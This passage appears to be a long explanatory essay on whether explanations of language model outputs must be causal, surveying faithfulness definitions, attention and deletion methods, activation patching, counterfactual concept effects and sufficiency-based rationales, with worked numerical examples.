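# Must explanations of language models be causal? Counterfactual and sufficiency-based definitions of explanation

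## What is being explained, and what counts as getting it right

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns probabilities to words or labels. Its builders don't write the rules it follows, but adjust a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the outputs fit a body of examples. The finished program can be accurate even if nobody, including its builders, can say why it gave a particular output. An explanation method takes a model and one of its outputs and returns something meant to account for that output: a set of important words, a description of some internal parts, or a written justification.

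Researchers disagree about what makes an explanation of a language model's output correct. Some hold that it must cite something without which the output would have been different. Others want it to cite something that was enough to produce the output, whatever the other conditions were. Others think an explanation can be good without making a causal claim.

### From words to probabilities

The simplest case is a text classifier, which takes a text and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. A sentiment classifier for film reviews has two labels, so one number, the probability of "positive", sums up its output.

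A generative language model returns a longer list, which gives the probability of every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current generative language models. Some newer models fill in masked positions instead of writing from left to right, such as Steerling-8B, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes. In every case the thing to explain is a probability or a choice that follows from probabilities, and anyone who has the program can give it a different text and see the output.

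Between the words and the probabilities, many models use attention, a way of combining information from different positions in the text. For each position t the model computes two lists of numbers, a key kₜ and a value vₜ. It also computes a query q, which stands for whatever part of the model needs the information. In the small sentiment classifier that Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) analysed in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, the attention weight on position t is

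αₜ = exp(q·kₜ / √d) / Σᵤ exp(q·kᵤ / √d)

Here q·kₜ is the dot product of query and key (multiply the lists entry by entry and add up), d is the length of those lists, and the sum runs over all positions u. The division makes the weights add up to 1. Attention then returns a weighted average of the values:

ṽ = Σₜ αₜvₜ

Suppose three positions have attention weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and, for simplicity, single-number values 2, −1 and 0. The weighted average is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0 = 1.2. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) describes a two-label classifier whose last step multiplies this average by learned numbers and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, which gives the probability of "positive". An attention weight sets how much a position's value counts in the average. The weight is never negative, and a position with a large weight still adds little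 if its value is close to zero. The value at a position usually reflects neighbouring words too, because earlier stages of the model have mixed them in.

### What explanation methods return

An attention heatmap colours each word by its attention weight. The model already computes these weights, which is much of their appeal. But a transformer has many attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) in many layers, so someone has to decide which weights to show or how to average them. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) argued with Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace over whether the result explains anything.

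Saliency scores also attach a number to each word, but they start from the output. Gradient methods compute how fast the output changes as the numbers representing a word change slightly. Madsen and colleagues point out that people reading a heatmap of these scores usually want to know what would happen if the word were removed, and that the effect of a tiny change predicts the effect of removal only where the model is nearly linear.

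Leave-one-out deletion measures the large change directly. Remove one word, run the model again, and record the difference:

score of word w = p(whole text) − p(text without w)

*AISA* (2026), a safety-assistance framework for highway construction, scores the words of written narratives in this way, with p as the probability of the model's top-ranked label. A positive score means the word supported that label, and a negative score means the word pushed the model away from the label. *AISA* treats a score near zero as a sign that the prediction did not depend on the word.

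The method is at least a decade old. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from sentences about films and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. In the most accurate of their three networks, "masterpiece" had the highest score. Some words had negative scores. Erasing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", for example, improved the prediction. Negative scores are useful for finding errors, but explaining a wrong output requires scoring the label the model predicted, as *AISA* does.

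A rationale is a subset of the input words offered as the reason for an output. Unlike a heatmap, it marks each word as either included or excluded. Li and colleagues cite an early system by Tao Lei and co-authors in which a separate program extracts a piece of the text that leads to a similar decision when the model sees only that piece.

Accounts of internal components describe how parts of a model, such as neurons, attention heads or layers, produce its output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of "Nobel" and "Peace" and raises the score of "Prize". Nothing else in the model affects the completion. Real accounts have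 this form but are far messier.

Finally, a model can write out its reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes systems that answer first and explain afterwards, those that explain first, and those that produce both together. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. For example, when asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, it writes that the hypotenuse is 13 cm, then adds the sides to get 30 cm.

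These methods can disagree about a single output. Lopardo and colleagues applied several of them to one review, and all marked "questionable" as highly significant. The attention weights, whether averaged over the heads or taken at their maximum, ranked "popular" first, unlike every other method. Only two methods showed a negative contribution: one that multiplies gradients by the input, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. We need a standard of correctness to judge which of these heatmaps is wrong.

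### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most of this literature cites the standard from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which separates two properties that earlier work often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. If developers train a program to imitate human-written explanations, its explanations will tend to sound right, but nothing in the training ties them to the model's computation. High plausibility with low faithfulness is the dangerous combination. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation gives the actual basis for the prediction.

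They argue that a test of faithfulness should therefore not involve human judgement, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help people do their work without being faithful. Their example is a heatmap system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would do better, even though every heatmap would be wrong about which words mattered. When designers call a model interpretable by construction, they think that claim needs testing too.

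### Three assumptions behind the tests

If people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, it has to be tested some other way. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness in the literature, only tests that researchers had devised for their own papers. They traced these tests to three assumptions, none of which they endorsed.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method fails if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. It also fails if the explanation, used as a small model itself, makes different decisions from the original model; researchers call the rate of agreement "fidelity". When the explanation can't be run as a program, people can try to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation instead. Taken literally,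 the model assumption is false for ordinary software, because two sorting programs can produce identical results on every input while using different algorithms.

The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning about them is similar. An explanation that changes a lot when the input and output barely change is therefore suspect. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this test is better for refuting an explanation method than for confirming one, because a single bad case is enough to refute it, while confirming it would require checking a vast number of inputs.

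Heatmaps depend on the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Erasure tests are based on this assumption: deleting the highest-scoring words should change the model's decision, and deleting the lowest-scoring words should not. Independence is a strong requirement for language, where one word can reverse the effect of the next, and Jacovi and Goldberg say that criticism of the linearity assumption is justified.

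Tests like these make it easy to show that a method is unfaithful. Researchers kept doing so for both attention and saliency, but Jacovi and Goldberg thought this work was unproductive. They argued that an explanation approximates the model, so it loses information and must be wrong for some inputs. They called strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or reliable only in one region of inputs. They are right that there will be failures, but their argument doesn't establish how many, and users need to know that. They also left it to others to work out how to measure degrees of faithfulness. Six years later, Sun reports that researchers still assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that conclusions can vary with the task and the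 model.

### Is "reflects the process" a causal claim?

One reason for the lack of a scale is that the definition leaves its main term undefined. Jacovi and Goldberg ask what a model's reasoning process is and how one could compare two such processes. They do not say whether an explanation that reflects the process must state what caused the output. Only some of the tests they collected are causal. An erasure test measures how the output changes when certain words are removed, which is a causal effect. A fidelity score measures only whether two sets of decisions match, and they can match even if the mechanisms that produced them have nothing in common.

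Later authors have filled the gap in different ways. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction of the computation, meaning a simplified causal model that keeps the parts that matter and the relations between them. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) likewise requires the cited reasons to be "causally linked" to the output. Madsen and colleagues, who complain that most definitions are informal, offer a numerical one. An explanation is faithful if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input or the model's internal values, provided the model was trained to handle such changes.

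*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) sets a weaker requirement. It counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. In principle, an explanation could do that by citing something that reliably predicts the output but doesn't cause it. *RFEval* (2026) states that there is no consensus definition of faithfulness. Its working definition has a causal condition (changing the written reasoning must change what follows) and a consistency condition (the reasoning and the answer must take the same position).

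### The causal vocabulary

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and lets the rest of the system respond, whereas observation only shows which things occur together. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with models that refuse harmful requests. If researchers can predict refusals from certain internal values, they have found an association, but some earlier part of the model may be causing both the values and the refusals. If they overwrite those values and the refusal rate changes, they have found the effect of an intervention.

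A counterfactual describes what the output for one particular input would have been if something had been different. For a prompt that got a harmful answer, one can ask what change to the model's internal values would have produced a refusal. Such questions are unusually easy to answer for computer programs, because the same prompt can be run again with one thing changed. The answer holds for that run, and Joshi and colleagues warn against extending it to other prompts without further assumptions.

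A factor is necessary for an output if the output would have changed without it. It is sufficient if its presence guarantees the output even when other factors are removed or varied within a stated range. For example, oxygen is necessary for a house fire but not sufficient.

Patching applies these ideas to components by replacing a component's value on one input with its value on another. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the procedure with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal values. She then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's value with the saved one, and measures how much the scores of "Rome" and "Paris" change. She repeats this for each component of interest. Ablation, the older technique of setting a component to zero, would disturb everything the component does. Because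 the two prompts differ only in the landmark, patching picks out the components that deal with the landmark. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that a value from one run may not fit the context of the other.

The direction of copying determines whether the experiment tests necessity or sufficiency. The behaviour occurs on the clean prompt but not on the corrupted one. Copying corrupted values into the clean run shows which components are necessary to maintain the behaviour, while copying clean values into the corrupted run shows which are sufficient to restore it. In the "Nobel Peace" example, corrupting the attention head, the neuron or the representation of either word destroys the answer "Prize", so all are necessary. Restoring the neuron's value alone brings the answer back, but restoring the head alone does not. "Sufficient" here means only enough to restore the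 answer on the corrupted prompts in the experiment.

The same kind of experiment works with words. The table gives the probability of "positive" that a sentiment classifier assigns to two short reviews, "brilliant and moving" and "not bad", when it receives both key words of a review, only one, or neither. The classifier, reviews and numbers are invented.

| Key words present | "brilliant and moving" | "not bad" |
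|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Only the first ("brilliant" / "not") | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Only the second ("moving" / "bad") | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.40 |

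## The view that an explanation must say what would have changed the output

A counterfactual definition of explanation handles "not bad" more easily than the other review in the table. The classifier gives "not bad" a 0.85 probability of being positive. Deleting "not" leaves "bad", which gets 0.05, so the score of "not" is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. Deleting "bad" leaves "not", which gets 0.35, so the score of "bad" is 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50. If the label is "positive" whenever the probability is above 0.5, deleting either word reverses the label, so both words were necessary.

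The positive score for "bad" is the surprising one. A person marking up the review by eye would probably count "bad" as a negative word, and on its own it does lower the probability from 0.40 to 0.05. Next to "not", it raises the probability, which we can discover by asking what the output would have been without "bad".

The simplest version of the counterfactual view is that an explanation of an output is correct only if it cites something without which the output would have been different. A more demanding version requires every explanation to let us work out how the output would have varied as the cited factors varied.

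### From laws to counterfactuals

Both forms come from philosophy of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the modern debate began with the deductive-nomological model, most influentially defended by Carl Hempel. This model doesn't mention causes and defines explaining an event as deducing it from laws of nature and a description of the particular conditions.

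Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole is a well-known objection. Suppose a flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Since light travels in straight lines, the shadow must be 10 metres long, and this deduction explains the shadow's length. We can also use the same law and angle to deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length. This second deduction is equally valid, but it doesn't explain the pole's height. The difference shows up when somebody interferes. Sawing the pole in half shortens the shadow to 5 metres, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its far end doesn't change the pole's height.

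Many philosophers concluded from cases like this that a theory of explanation must include causes. Others disagree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) leaves recent non-causal accounts to a separate entry. The flagpole case still shows that being able to infer one thing from another is not enough to explain it. Someone who knows a sentiment classifier well can infer from an output of 0.05 that the review probably contained a complaint, but the output doesn't explain why the complaint was there.

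The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, and that particular events have no other kind of explanation. He also analysed causation itself in terms of counterfactuals. In the basic version of this analysis, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, "c caused e" means something like "if c had not occurred, e would not have occurred". To judge such a statement, we consider the situation without c that is otherwise most like the actual one, and ask whether e is absent too. Few philosophers now accept so simple an analysis, and its best-known problem is redundant causes.

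The flagpole also poses a problem for this view. It seems natural to say that if the shadow had been shorter, the pole would have been shorter, because nothing else could have shortened the shadow. Lewis had to rule out this kind of backwards reasoning. The philosopher James Woodward later ruled it out by making interventions part of his definition. The change to the shadow has to come from outside, as it does with the lamp, and not from altering the pole.

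Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) applied Woodward's account of explanation to language models in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*. The account's central requirement is that an explanation must answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, which means it must show whether and how the outcome would have changed if the cited factors had been different. The interventions that establish this must be surgical. For example, if A affects C both directly and through B, measuring A's direct influence on C requires holding B constant while changing A.

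Woodward requires more of an explanation than a single true counterfactual. For example, Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, describe adversarial attacks on language models as edits that people barely notice, such as a typo or an extra space, which change a model's prediction. If an extra space changed the prediction, then it is true that the output would have been different without it. But this counterfactual gives us almost no idea what any other change would do, so it explains very little.

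Another argument for the counterfactual view is practical. Grimsley and colleagues point out that people want explanations of automated decisions partly to hold developers to the law and partly to learn how to get a different decision. Both uses depend on counterfactuals. An applicant who suspects discrimination wants to know whether the answer would have been different if she had been a man. An applicant who plans to reapply will waste his effort if the explanation names something that made no difference.

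### Encoding is not use

In language research, the argument usually starts from probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, from a model's internal values. If the probe is accurate, the model encodes the property, meaning that the information can be extracted from those values. Calderon and Reichart warn that a model can encode a property without using it to make predictions.

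Joshi and colleagues also point out that many different probes can reach the same accuracy while relying on different patterns in the internal values. So even if the model does use the property, an accurate probe may have found a pattern that plays no part in the computation. To find out, researchers have to change the candidate values and see whether the output changes.

The same gap between association and use appears when researchers look only at inputs and outputs. Take an invented classifier that ignores every remark about service in a restaurant review and responds only to the food. It gives 0.9 to reviews that praise the food and 0.2 to all others. Good restaurants tend to do both things well, so suppose that 90% of the reviews that praise the service also praise the food, against 20% of the reviews that complain about the service. The average outputs for the two groups are:

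service praised: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83

service criticised: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

Service has no effect on this classifier's output, but a researcher who compared the groups would find a difference of 0.49 and might report that the effect is large. The quality of the food is a confounder. It affects the output and also varies with the service, so it produces an association between service and the output.

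Calderon and Reichart accept that correlations are enough for some purposes. In one study they cite, researchers interpreted a model's representations of Facebook posts and identified boredom as a possible risk factor for suicidal thoughts. Such a finding is a useful hypothesis that a controlled study can test. But most users want to know why a model made a particular prediction, and Calderon and Reichart argue that establishing causality is essential for that.

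### The causal effect of a concept

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, turned this argument into a definition and a theorem. They explain predictions in terms of concepts, such as what a review conveys about the service. They cannot delete a concept as they could a word, because it may be spread over the whole text, so they start with a causal graph of how texts are produced. In their graph for restaurant reviews, unobserved circumstances influence four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise), which in turn influence the text and the star rating. Unobserved factors such as writing style also influence the text, which is the model's only input.

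Let T be a concept, t and t′ two of its values, and f(x) the model's output on text x. The notation do(T = t′), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for an intervention that sets T to t′. E stands for the average over the texts that the process would then produce. The average causal effect of the concept is

CaCE(T, t, t′) = E[f(x′) | do(T = t′)] − E[f(x′) | do(T = t)]

and the individual effect, for one actual text xₜ in which the concept has the value t, is

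ICaCE(xₜ, T, t′) = E[f(x′) | xₜ, do(T = t′)] − f(xₜ)

When the concept is service, the first formula compares the model's average output if service were good in every review with its average output if service were bad in every review. The second takes one review that complains about the service and compares the model's output on it with its output on the review that would have existed if the service had been good. Both effects are correctly zero for the invented classifier that responds only to food.

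Nobody can rerun a diner's evening with a different waiter, so Gat and colleagues approximate the missing text and take the difference in outputs:

estimated effect = f(approximate counterfactual) − f(original text)

One example is a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. The counterfactual version keeps the praise but makes the waiter friendly. If this change raised a classifier's probability of "positive" from 0.55 to 0.93 (invented numbers), the estimated effect of service on this output would be 0.38.

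They tried two ways of finding such texts. In the first, they instructed a large language model to rewrite the review, changing one concept and keeping the confounding concepts fixed. In the second, called matching, they searched existing reviews for one that has the new value of the concept and is otherwise similar. For this search, they trained a text encoder (a program that turns texts into lists of numbers) to place a review close to its counterfactuals and valid matches, and far from texts in which some other concept differs.

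### Order-faithfulness and the theorem

Gat and colleagues do not require an explanation method to get the size of an effect right. They only require it to put effects in the right order. Suppose a method S gives a score to any change in a concept. For two changes, C₁ from c₁ to c₁′ and C₂ from c₂ to c₂′, the method is order-faithful if

E[S(C₁, c₁, c₁′)] > E[S(C₂, c₂, c₂′)] exactly when CaCE(C₁, c₁, c₁′) > CaCE(C₂, c₂, c₂′)

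The E on the left is the average over datasets the process could produce. The paper's example is a model for hiring decisions. An employer who wants to know whether the model is fair needs to know whether gender affects its output more than experience does. A method that ranks them in the wrong order would leave the employer worse off than no explanation at all would.

The theorem has two parts. First, methods based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful for every text-generating process and every pair of changes. Second, for any process and any non-causal method, there is a slightly modified version of the process, a model and a pair of changes for which the method is not order-faithful.

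The first part has a short proof. Gat and colleagues define an approximate counterfactual as a text on which the model's output equals its output on the true counterfactual plus an error that averages to zero. Averaging over many texts removes the errors and leaves exactly the average causal effect, so the effects are also ordered correctly.

The second part needs a construction. Gat and colleagues define a non-causal method as any function of the observed texts, the model's outputs on them and the values of the concept in question. Suppose such a method correctly ranks C₁ above C₂, and let d be the difference between their effects. Now add a hidden confounder C₀ that fully determines whether C₁ takes the value c₁: it does so when C₀ = 0 and never otherwise. Replace the model with

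f′(x) = f(x) + 2d·[C₁ = c₁] − 2d·[C₀ = 0]

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. In the observed data the two brackets are always equal, so the added terms cancel and f′ gives the same output as f on every text. The method receives the same data as before and must return the same scores.

An intervention on C₁ breaks the link with C₀, and the terms no longer cancel. Changing C₁ from c₁ to c₁′ removes the first added term and leaves the second alone, which lowers the effect of C₁ by 2d. If the effects of C₁ and C₂ were originally 0.30 and 0.20, then d is 0.10 and the new effect of C₁ is 0.10, half that of C₂. The correct order has reversed, but the method still ranks C₁ first. (In the published proof the two added terms have the opposite signs, which would raise the effect of C₁ instead of lowering it. Swapping the signs, as here, repairs the argument.)

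### What the theorem proves to a doubter

Order-faithfulness is defined in terms of causal effects, so the theorem can't persuade anyone who doubts that faithfulness is causal. Someone who counts an explanation as faithful when it helps people predict a model's outputs on related texts could accept the proof and keep that definition. f and f′ give identical outputs on the texts that actually occur, so an explanation that helps people predict the outputs of f on those texts works equally well for f′.

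Gat and colleagues defend their criterion by arguing that a method does not accurately reflect the model's reasoning if it ranks one concept above another that has a greater effect. This is hard to deny when the method's scores are supposed to measure influence, since influence is a causal notion. But the argument does not apply to an explanation that makes no claim about influence.

A reader might accept a causal standard but want a different one from order-faithfulness on average effects. Suppose one concept raises the output by 0.5 in half of all reviews and lowers it by 0.5 in the other half, while a second concept always raises it by 0.05. The first concept has an average effect of zero, so an order-faithful method must rank it below the second, although the model depends far more on the first. This dependence would be visible in the individual effects, but the theorem is about averages.

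The second part also covers fewer methods than the phrase "non-causal" suggests. It applies to methods that use only observed texts, outputs and concept values. Leave-one-out deletion runs the model on altered texts, and gradients and attention weights come from inside the model, so the theorem doesn't show that any of these fails. The theorem also guarantees only that some bad case exists, so Calderon and Reichart went further than the proof when they later described it as a demonstration that non-causal methods "often" fail to give faithful explanations.

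A matching program looks up existing reviews and the model's outputs on them, so it also counts as a non-causal method under the definition above. It is exempt from the second part of the theorem only if its errors average to zero, which a hidden confounder can prevent. Rewriting by a language model depends on the same assumption. If the rewriter tends to make the whole review warmer whenever it makes the waiter friendlier, its errors are all in the same direction and the guarantee no longer holds. Much of the contrast between the two parts of the theorem therefore comes from making this favourable assumption for only one group of methods.

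As constructed, f′ responds to the concepts directly, which a language model can't do. Gat and colleagues reply that in practice the hidden factor could leave some trace in the text. If it does, f and f′ differ only on texts that combine the trace with a value of C₁ that never accompanies it in the data. A researcher who wants to know how the model treats those combinations has to make such texts and run the model on them, because collecting more ordinary reviews won't reveal it.

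### The test on restaurant reviews

Gat and colleagues tested their methods on CEBaB (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark), which an earlier team, including Gat and two of his co-authors, built from restaurant reviews on OpenTable. Human annotators edited each review to make a specific change, such as turning a positive verdict on the service into a negative one. The benchmark covers four concepts, each with three possible values, which gives 24 kinds of change. Gat and colleagues used their methods to explain three small models trained to predict star ratings (DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa) and two versions of Llama 2 prompted to do the same. Each model returned probabilities for one to five stars.

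For every review and change, the experimenters subtracted the model's output on the original from its output on the human edit, and treated the difference as the true effect. They measured how far each method's estimate was from that effect. The table gives this error averaged over the five models, the 24 changes and three distance measures, so lower is better.

| Source of the comparison text | One text | Ten texts, averaged |
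|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, instructions only | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random review that agrees on the other concepts | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value of the concept | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting was clearly more accurate than matching, and using ten texts instead of one helped every method. Matching was faster, taking about a quarter of a second to explain 100 reviews, against roughly four minutes for ChatGPT. But it was limited by the collection it had to search. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to that collection, their encoder's error fell to 0.09. CEBaB had already reported that the second-to-last method in the table, though it looks crude, did better than all seven of the other explanation methods tested there.

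These numbers are good evidence that a program can estimate the effect a human editor would have produced. The benchmark assumes the counterfactual definition, so the numbers are not evidence for it. The models are also old, and the newest is from 2023.

A second experiment used tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate change. GPT-4 rewrote them to sound as if someone else, such as a teenager or a farmer, had written them. ChatGPT's rewrites again had the lowest error, 0.39, against 0.59 for the trained encoder and 0.66 for random matches. But here another language model had written the edits used as ground truth, which Gat and colleagues acknowledge may have favoured ChatGPT's rewrites.

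### A graph of the writers

The causal graph describes how people come to write reviews and contains nothing about the inside of the model. Gat and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the same edited texts work for any number of models, so a developer can use them to rank models by, for example, gender bias. However, somebody, usually an expert in the field, has to supply the graph, and the results depend on it.

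The graph determines what the rewriter must hold fixed. To measure the effect of service on the output, the rewriter must keep food, ambiance and noise as they were. It must not hold the star rating fixed, because the rating is a common effect of all four concepts. Among three-star reviews, bad service will tend to go with good food, because something must have offset the bad service to bring the rating up to three stars. Holding the rating constant would therefore create an association between service and food that has nothing to do with the model.

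In a medical example from Gat and colleagues, a classifier suggests a diagnosis from a patient's written description of her symptoms, which include a bad cough and a sore throat. A bad cough can cause a sore throat, so there are two ways to work out what the output would have been if the cough had been milder. Changing the cough but keeping the sore throat gives the direct effect, while also letting the sore throat improve gives the total effect. When GPT-4 received instructions that allowed the sore throat to improve, one of its rewrites of the description left the throat painful and another made it only slightly sore.

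Only the direct effect reliably explains the classifier. If a classifier ignored coughs and responded only to sore throats, cough would still have a total effect on its output, because milder coughs mean fewer sore throats. That effect comes from the illness, and a doctor would be wrong to conclude from it that the classifier responds to coughs. Average effects can mislead in a similar way. The average effect of service on a classifier's output may differ between reviews of expensive restaurants and reviews of canteens, even though its parameters are the same.

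The situation most like the actual one, which Lewis's analysis relies on, is thus easy to specify for a computer program but hard for a text. For example, it is partly a matter of judgement how the same review would have read if the service had been better.

### Three rungs of evidence

Joshi and colleagues use a more general scheme, also from Pearl, that sorts causal questions into three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. They use refusals as an example to show which claims each rung supports. In this example, y is the model's behaviour (refusing or complying) and h is its internal values at some layer.

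On the first rung, researchers check whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, they can conclude that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal.

On the second rung, they overwrite the internal values with chosen ones, h̃, and compare p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary rate of refusal. If the two differ, intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't establish that they have found the single mechanism behind refusal, or that the result will hold for new ways of tricking the model.

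The third rung concerns a single run, such as one where the model answered a harmful prompt. Researchers need a causal model of how the system works to extend a finding about that run to other prompts.

The counterfactual definition of explanation belongs on the third rung, since it concerns what a particular output would have been. By this standard, researchers often claim more than they have shown, and Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models, published between 2021 and 2026, and recorded the rung of each claim's method and wording. "Correlates with" counted as first-rung wording, "causally affects" as second, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as third.

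Of the 185 scorable claims, 99 (53.5%) had wording on a higher rung than the method. The gap was one rung in 76 cases, typically because researchers had changed a component and then described it as the mechanism, and two rungs in the other 23. The rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't seem to be the reason.

The exact percentage deserves little weight. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding under human supervision. When seven models repeated the task with fixed instructions, the share of claims they coded as having a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 41.9%. The seven models' agreement about the rung of the wording was 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This was below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance.

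Some of the coding rules also pushed the figure up. Hedges were ignored, so a claim that a component "may encode" something counted the same as a claim that it does. "The circuit" counted as a claim that there is only one, even if the writers just meant the circuit they had found. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified the claims whose gap rested only on conventional phrases like this, the figure fell to 47.0%. The coding rules also put the verb "encodes" on the third rung, but the paper's checklist for other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association.

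Joshi and colleagues say that their figure measures how readers could interpret the wording and is no reason to distrust the findings themselves. That seems right. Their difficulty with the word "encodes" is fairly good evidence that the field has no settled vocabulary for what its methods establish. It also supports their demand that researchers state which causal quantity they are estimating. They make the same demand of pragmatists, who judge methods by their usefulness.

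### When no single word makes a difference

The review "brilliant and moving" is a harder case for the counterfactual view. The classifier gives it a probability of 0.97. Removing either "brilliant" or "moving" lowers the probability to 0.95, so each word gets a score of 0.97 − 0.95 = 0.02, and the label stays the same. If an explanation must cite a word whose removal would have changed the label, this label has no explanation.

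A defender can reply that deleting single words was the wrong test. Deleting both words lowers the probability by 0.57, to 0.40, so the output would have been different without the praise. Woodward's requirement allows for this because it covers joint changes. But people who ask why the classifier labelled the review positive would usually accept a shorter answer, that it contains the word "brilliant". That word alone is enough to give a probability of 0.95.

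## The view that an explanation must be enough to secure the output

On the sufficiency view, "brilliant" is a correct explanation of a classifier's positive label for the review "brilliant and moving", because that word alone is enough to secure the label. We can test this by hiding the other words and running the classifier on what is left.

People can also apply such an explanation to other texts. If "brilliant" secures a positive label, a reader can expect the same label the next time the word appears. A high deletion score doesn't justify that expectation. In "not bad", "not" has the higher deletion score, 0.80, but on its own it lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.40 to 0.35. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) make this criticism of LIME in *Anchors*. LIME gave "not" a positive weight in one sentence, so readers might expect "not" to support a positive label in a second sentence,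 where it did not.

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) object to Li and colleagues' method of searching for words whose removal would reverse a decision. Such words may matter only because of the text around them, as "not" does in "not bad", so a reader who sees them alone can't tell why the model reached its decision.

### Rationales that a program learns to extract

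Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built sufficiency into the model itself. Their system has two networks. The generator reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of selection. The encoder receives only the selected words and predicts from them, for example, how many stars a reviewer gave a beer for its appearance. Nobody shows the generator which words are right. Training adjusts both networks together to keep the average of this cost low:

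cost = (prediction from selected words − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches)

A switch is a place where a selected word stands next to an unselected one. The constant λ₁ sets the penalty for length, counted in selected words, and λ₂ sets the penalty for fragmentation, counted in switches. In one review, the rationale for five stars was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". These six words form a single run with a switch at each end, so their penalty is 6λ₁ + 2λ₂. Six words scattered through the review would have a penalty of 6λ₁ + 12λ₂.

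Lei and colleagues tested the system on about 1,000 reviews in which annotators had marked which aspect of the beer each sentence discussed. For appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences about appearance, against 80.6% for a model that selected words by attention. For palate, the figures were 80.2% and 65.3%. These percentages measure plausibility, which is agreement with human readers. Sufficiency needs no test in this system because the encoder receives only the selected words.

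The method can't explain an existing model, so developers have to switch to the new system, which is often less accurate. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) compared systems of this type with similar models that read the whole text. The error rate was about three times as high in the worst case, and no higher in a few cases. In return, a developer who finds a mistake should be able to tell whether the system picked the wrong words or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones.

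### Rules that hold while the other words change

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to explain models without replacing them. An anchor for a text x is a set A of words from x such that

P(f(z) = f(x)) ≥ τ, for texts z drawn from D(z | A)

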